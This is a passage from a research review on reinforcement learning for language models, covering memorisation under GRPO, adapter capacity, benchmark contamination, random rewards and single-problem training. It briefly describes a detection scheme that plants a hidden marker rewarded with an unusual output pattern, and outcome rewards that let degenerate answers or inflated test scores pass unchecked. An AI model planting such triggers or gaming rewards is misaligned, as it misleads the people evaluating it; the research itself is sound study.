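RL stores more when the model already produces the text. Tan and colleagues also trained their adapter on three-digit addition, which the model could do 77% of the time before training. SFT and GRPO both raised this to about 94% to 95%. To measure storage, they calculated how much more training shortened the codelength of the training answers than that of unseen answers, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other sums. SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and GRPO stored about 57. Both amounts are small, at most 0.1 bits per example, but GRPO's is clearly above zero.

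Wrong statements can also enter the weights this way. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six Qwen and OLMo models with GRPO on factual questions. They took false statements from answers that had the right final result, then turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of four options.

After the model was rewarded for an answer containing a false statement, it chose that statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements in answers to questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. Among the rewarded statements, the increase was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the statement later in the answer. This is expected because an outcome reward does not separate a corrected mistake from the rest of the answer.

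The effect was stronger on harder questions, probably because GRPO gives rare correct answers a larger advantage, which also reinforces any false statements in them more strongly. A KL penalty reduced the effect by only about half a point.

These figures do not measure verbatim memorisation, because choosing a claim from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. A stricter control would use false statements from unrewarded answers to the same training questions. Still, the experiment shows why the limit of one bit per reward does not limit how much text the model can store. The reward supplies one bit about which answers are right, but the update can reinforce hundreds of tokens that the model happened to write.

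Chen, Yuan and Kairouz used this property to detect whether a developer had trained on private documents. They placed a marker in some documents and, when the marker was present, rewarded answers that contained an unusual pattern, such as a string of capital letters. They also had to tell the model to write the pattern, because RL can only reward outputs that the model samples. The association was detectable in the trained models with an AUROC of 0.756, compared with 0.537 for the random string in the prompt. In one dataset, however, the marker made the pattern only about 8% more likely (a log-probability increase of about 0.08).

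Other detection methods look for changes in the model's answers. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's answers to the same prompt become more alike if that prompt was in its RL training. Its detector samples several answers and measures how many edits separate the most similar ones. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also finds that a model's behaviour on a prompt is a better sign of exposure than its fit to a fixed answer.

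The RLVR model that Dai and colleagues tested also showed such a trace. Its accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the held-out ones. The resulting gap of 8.2 points is uncertain (range 0.8 to 15.9), and it could come from memorised answers or from learned methods that suited the training problems.

### How much an adapter can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured models' maximum storage by training them on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting it must come from memorisation. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models. The figure depends on the model and the task. The two-bit estimate that Thinking Machines used is for factual knowledge, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) notes. *How Large Must a Model Be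 to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits for random labels.

Tan and colleagues repeated the random-token test with adapters on a small model of 2.2 million parameters:

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, MLP layers | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention | 37,000 | 2.03 |
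| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| 190 vectors added to the input | 36,000 | 0.19 |

Going from rank 1 to rank 16 made the adapter 16 times larger, and it stored about 23 times as much training text in total. Placement mattered even more in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where adapters on the MLP layers stored over four times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention matrices. This may be another reason attention-only adapters did worse in Thinking Machines' experiments.

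At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the 13 numbers of a TinyLoRA adapter would hold 26 to 47 bits, compared with the 208 bits needed to write the numbers down. That is enough to store at most four answers, each from a range of 1,000. The true capacity may be lower, because the smallest adapter in the table is almost 1,000 times larger and the input vectors show that some kinds of trainable parameter store much less than others.

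Ordinary adapters, even at rank one, can store enough training text to create a privacy risk. A rank-one adapter for Llama 3.1 8B can store an estimated 6 million bits, which would be enough for about 6,000 written solutions of 1,000 tokens each.

Lack of space cannot explain why GRPO failed to store the planted secrets. The rank-4 adapter had 2.2 million parameters and could hold over 4 million bits, while the eight-digit secrets totalled about 950 bits. SFT stored more than half of those bits in the same adapter. It is unknown whether a higher rank makes a model memorise more during RL, because the capacity measurements all come from training on supplied text and the comparison with GRPO used only rank 4.

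## Contaminated benchmarks, random rewards and training on one problem

Much of a model's pretraining text comes from the web, where many mathematics tests are available with solutions, so the model may have memorised a test's questions and answers before RL. Researchers call this contamination. If RL merely helps the model retrieve those answers, a very small change to its weights could raise its score without making it better at mathematics. That might also explain why TinyLoRA helped Qwen models more than Llama models.

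### Completing test problems from their opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for contamination by giving models only the first part of each test problem. When the prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact remaining words, which ask when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$-th power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

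The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60% of the text.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (school competitions) | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
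| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen correctly answered 2.0% and Llama 1.0%.

This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained many MATH-500 questions, but weaker evidence that the model stored the answers, because a model that recalls the rest of a question can then work out the answer.

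### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

If a model already has what it needs to answer a test, it might improve even when the reward is useless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
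| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were the starting model's most common answers to problems it usually got wrong. Many were close to the right answer, so rewarding them could still reinforce mostly correct reasoning, whereas random rewards carry no information about which reasoning is correct.

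The gains from these unusual rewards were much smaller on the AIME 2025 problems, which are newer than the models. Scores changed by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards worked clearly better. Llama and OLMo 2 models rarely improved with random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to the Qwen2.5-Math models' tendency to write Python code in their answers. Before training, 65.0% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers contained code. The model could not run the code, so it had to write the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (A table in the paper lists 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Coin-toss rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

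One test of whether code was a cause of the improvement was to make models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%, so using code helps only a model that is good at it.

They also tried rewarding only answers without Python. The box reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewards for wrong answers raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. More frequent use of code therefore explains only part of the gains.

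### How a coin toss can favour common answers

With coin-toss rewards, every answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the policy gradient averages to zero. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping makes the average nonzero. GRPO typically clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one at 0.8 and 1.2.

Above 1.2, clipping blocks updates that would raise the token's probability further but allows updates that would lower it. Below 0.8, it blocks further decreases and allows increases. Averaged over many coin tosses, the result is:

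| Ratio of new to old probability | Average push on the token |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | None |
| Above 1.2 | Down |

Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper clipping limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, but it can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, so clipping can only push its probability up. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

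When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, their main runs showed no comparable rise in code or accuracy over 650 steps. Some runs without clipping that used other random seeds improved by chance and others got worse, so clipping may not be necessary for a gain. In their 2026 revision, they make clipping their main explanation and warn that such gains need not reflect better reasoning.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive a limit on the bias from clipping and argue that the bias is too weak to teach the model anything useful. In their account, clipping makes the model's answers less varied, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They propose instead that random rewards do harm by reinforcing wrong answers, and that a strong model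 writes fewer of those. This helps explain why strong models are harmed less, but it is a weaker explanation of why they improve.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using two versions of OLMo 2 7B. One came from the end of the main pretraining stage, and the other had trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. Both learned from the same saved answers with the same coin-toss rewards and were tested on newly generated arithmetic problems. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. The number of wrong answers that earned a reward was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference.

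In the best run, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in that group of 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Choosing the best run requires knowing which answers are right, so the averages are a better guide to what random rewards can do.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training prompts contained no real questions, so the model could not have been retrieving stored answers to them. Training may have made it more likely to write a worked solution in the requested form.

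### The same rewards on new problems

Wu and colleagues tested models on both MATH-500 and new problems. On MATH-500, training with random or wrong rewards clearly raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as in Shao and colleagues' experiments, but had little effect on the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or lowered it. For the new problems, they generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers, fractions, squares and cubes, so no model could have seen them before.

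The right answers were often long decimals, so a reward only for exact answers would almost never have been 1. Wu and colleagues instead used a reward that depends on the distance between the model's answer $a$ and the right answer $b$:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 50 and the model writes 50.5, the reward is about 0.745.

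They trained separately on 700 expressions with five calculation steps and 700 with ten, keeping 300 of each for testing. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily. Random and wrong rewards gave at most small, unstable gains with five steps, and these gains faded with ten steps. Inverted rewards, high for bad answers and low for good ones, quickly ruined the model's performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason useless rewards work on MATH-500. But the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in other ways too. It doesn't require the model to interpret a written problem, and its correct reward gives partial credit. A habit that helps with MATH-500 might not help with long decimals, even if the model had never seen either test.

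Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was recalling memorised answers. As the model trained with wrong rewards, it became better at predicting the reference answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. Llama and OLMo did not show this divergence. Yan and colleagues could also strengthen or weaken the gains from this training by adjusting parts of the MLP layers near the middle of the model.

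However, Yan and colleagues counted any question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions it got right because of better formatting. Minerva Math was also one of the two tests with the largest changes, yet Qwen could complete almost none of its questions in Wu and colleagues' test. On LiveMathBench, which shows no sign of contamination, scores rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to formatting and abilities the model already had.

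### RL on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one geometry problem. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, with eight sampled answers per copy. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on the larger set.

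Another problem, about wind pressure on a sail, worked about as well. The model had to calculate a wind speed, the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the reference answer was 12.8. Before training, the model already answered 12.7 in 57.8% of samples and 12.8 in 6.3%, so it had little new mathematics to learn from this problem.

The model solved each training problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising. The average over the six tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem.

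The model can still learn through GRPO at this stage because it occasionally makes mistakes. At 99% accuracy, about 8% of groups of eight answers contain at least one wrong answer, or roughly ten of the 128 groups in a batch. The training loss also included an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output. Without it, the model improved little after step 150.

The model's answers to the sail problem began to break down at about step 1,400, by which point it had written roughly 1.4 million of them. By step 1,860, the answers mixed the correct calculation with meaningless fragments of code and several languages. The outcome reward checked only the final number, so this nonsense did not lower it. On test problems, the model still wrote readable solutions and scored 74% on MATH-500.

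Wang and colleagues also changed the reference answer and removed parts of the loss. These are the best MATH-500 scores for the sail problem:

| Training | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8, no other loss terms | 71.8% |
| Reward for 12.8, full loss | 74.8% |
| Reward for 12.7, full loss | 73.4% |
| Reward for 4, full loss | 57.0% |
| Reward for 929,725, full loss | 64.4% |
| Entropy bonus only | 63.4% |

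The entropy bonus alone raised the score by 27.4 points, about 70% of the gain from the full loss. Rewarding the wrong answer 929,725 did about as well, presumably because the model almost never gave that answer and so learned mainly from the bonus. Rewarding 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gave, was worse than giving no reward. Rewarding the right answer therefore helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on it.

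Much of that improvement seems to come from fixing the format of the model's answers. In one example from before training, the model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave a final answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to fixing such failures, whether they trained on one problem or the full set. With the sail problem, they also found some improvement beyond format.

The effect was smaller in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, whose MATH-500 score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem and to 43.2% after training on the larger set. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem can also improve answers in physics, chemistry and biology.

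### Recall, format or skill

RL could raise a test score by helping the model recall test answers, by correcting the format or length of its answers, or by making it use a real skill more effectively. Researchers can separate these explanations by testing on problems newer than the model, and by giving the starting model a suitable prompt and enough tokens to finish its answer.

| Explanation | Improves on new problems? | Beats a properly tested starting model? |
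|---|---|---|
| Recall of test answers | No | Possibly |
| Format or length | Yes | No |
| Stronger use of a real skill | Yes | Yes |

Many experiments lack the second check. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RL papers, including those on random rewards and one-problem training. In most of them, the reported starting scores were well below official or standardised results for the same models. Several models scored lower after RL than their starting models scored when tested properly.

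Wu and colleagues found the same problem with the chat template, which greatly lowered the scores of pretrained Qwen models. RL mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, even an irrelevant prompt raised this model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training with random rewards.

The experiment on new arithmetic problems provides the clearest evidence of a real skill, because it comes closest to passing both checks. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Occasional formatting mistakes by the starting model could not explain this, since only one of its 16 attempts had to be in the right form. Llama also improved, but it did not beat its starting model's best-of-16 score.

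In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the start of an answer separately from the choices that follow. They trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO, then changed how the starting model wrote its answers to 120 AIME problems.

| How the model wrote its answers | Problems solved per attempt |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% |
| Starting model, first word always "Alright" | 13.2% |
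| Same first word, starting model's top choice wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% |
| RL model's top choice wherever the two models disagreed | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The two models differed at only about 4% of tokens, yet using the RL model's tokens there recovered 90.5% of its gain. The opening word accounted for about a third of the gain, so most of it came from later tokens. Inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules did not have the same effect. These results are good evidence that RL teaches more than a better opening, but they don't rule out recall, because Qwen3's pretraining data may have included some of these problems.

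### New abilities or greater reliability

Even a real improvement in skill may only make the model more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. To check, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are right, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Researchers then average this over all problems. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. If RL raises its success rate to 90% on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four, pass@1 rises to 54% while pass@256 falls to 60%.

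Yue and colleagues reported this kind of reversal in 2025. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), their starting model eventually overtook the RL model as the number of attempts grew. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems the starting model rarely solves. RL seldom samples a correct answer to these problems, so it seldom reinforces one, and updates for other problems can make correct answers even rarer.

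Other evidence for a loss is less clear. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised the pass@1 of a Qwen3 14B model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. If the test had 30 problems, that drop would be one problem. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) compares which problems Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could solve within 256 attempts before and after GRPO. On average across five tests, the model gained 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3%. On MATH-500, the largest of the five, it gained 1.8% and lost only 0.6%.

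Guessing can also raise scores at high values of $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. A starting model with more varied answers may therefore score higher without being able to solve more problems.

RL seems more likely to extend what a model can do when the task has many steps or is less familiar. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that models trained to use tools moved further ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts increased. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of the test problems after RL, compared with 85.7% after SFT alone. The RL model solved 33 problems that the SFT model missed, and missed only one that the SFT model solved.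 The gap had begun to narrow by 256 attempts, so more attempts might narrow it further.

No finite number of attempts can prove that an ability is entirely new, because a language model gives almost any text some small probability. On long tasks, greater reliability can also have the same practical effect as a new ability. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the task about once in 27,000 attempts. If the success rate of each step rises to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time, even though it could already do every step.
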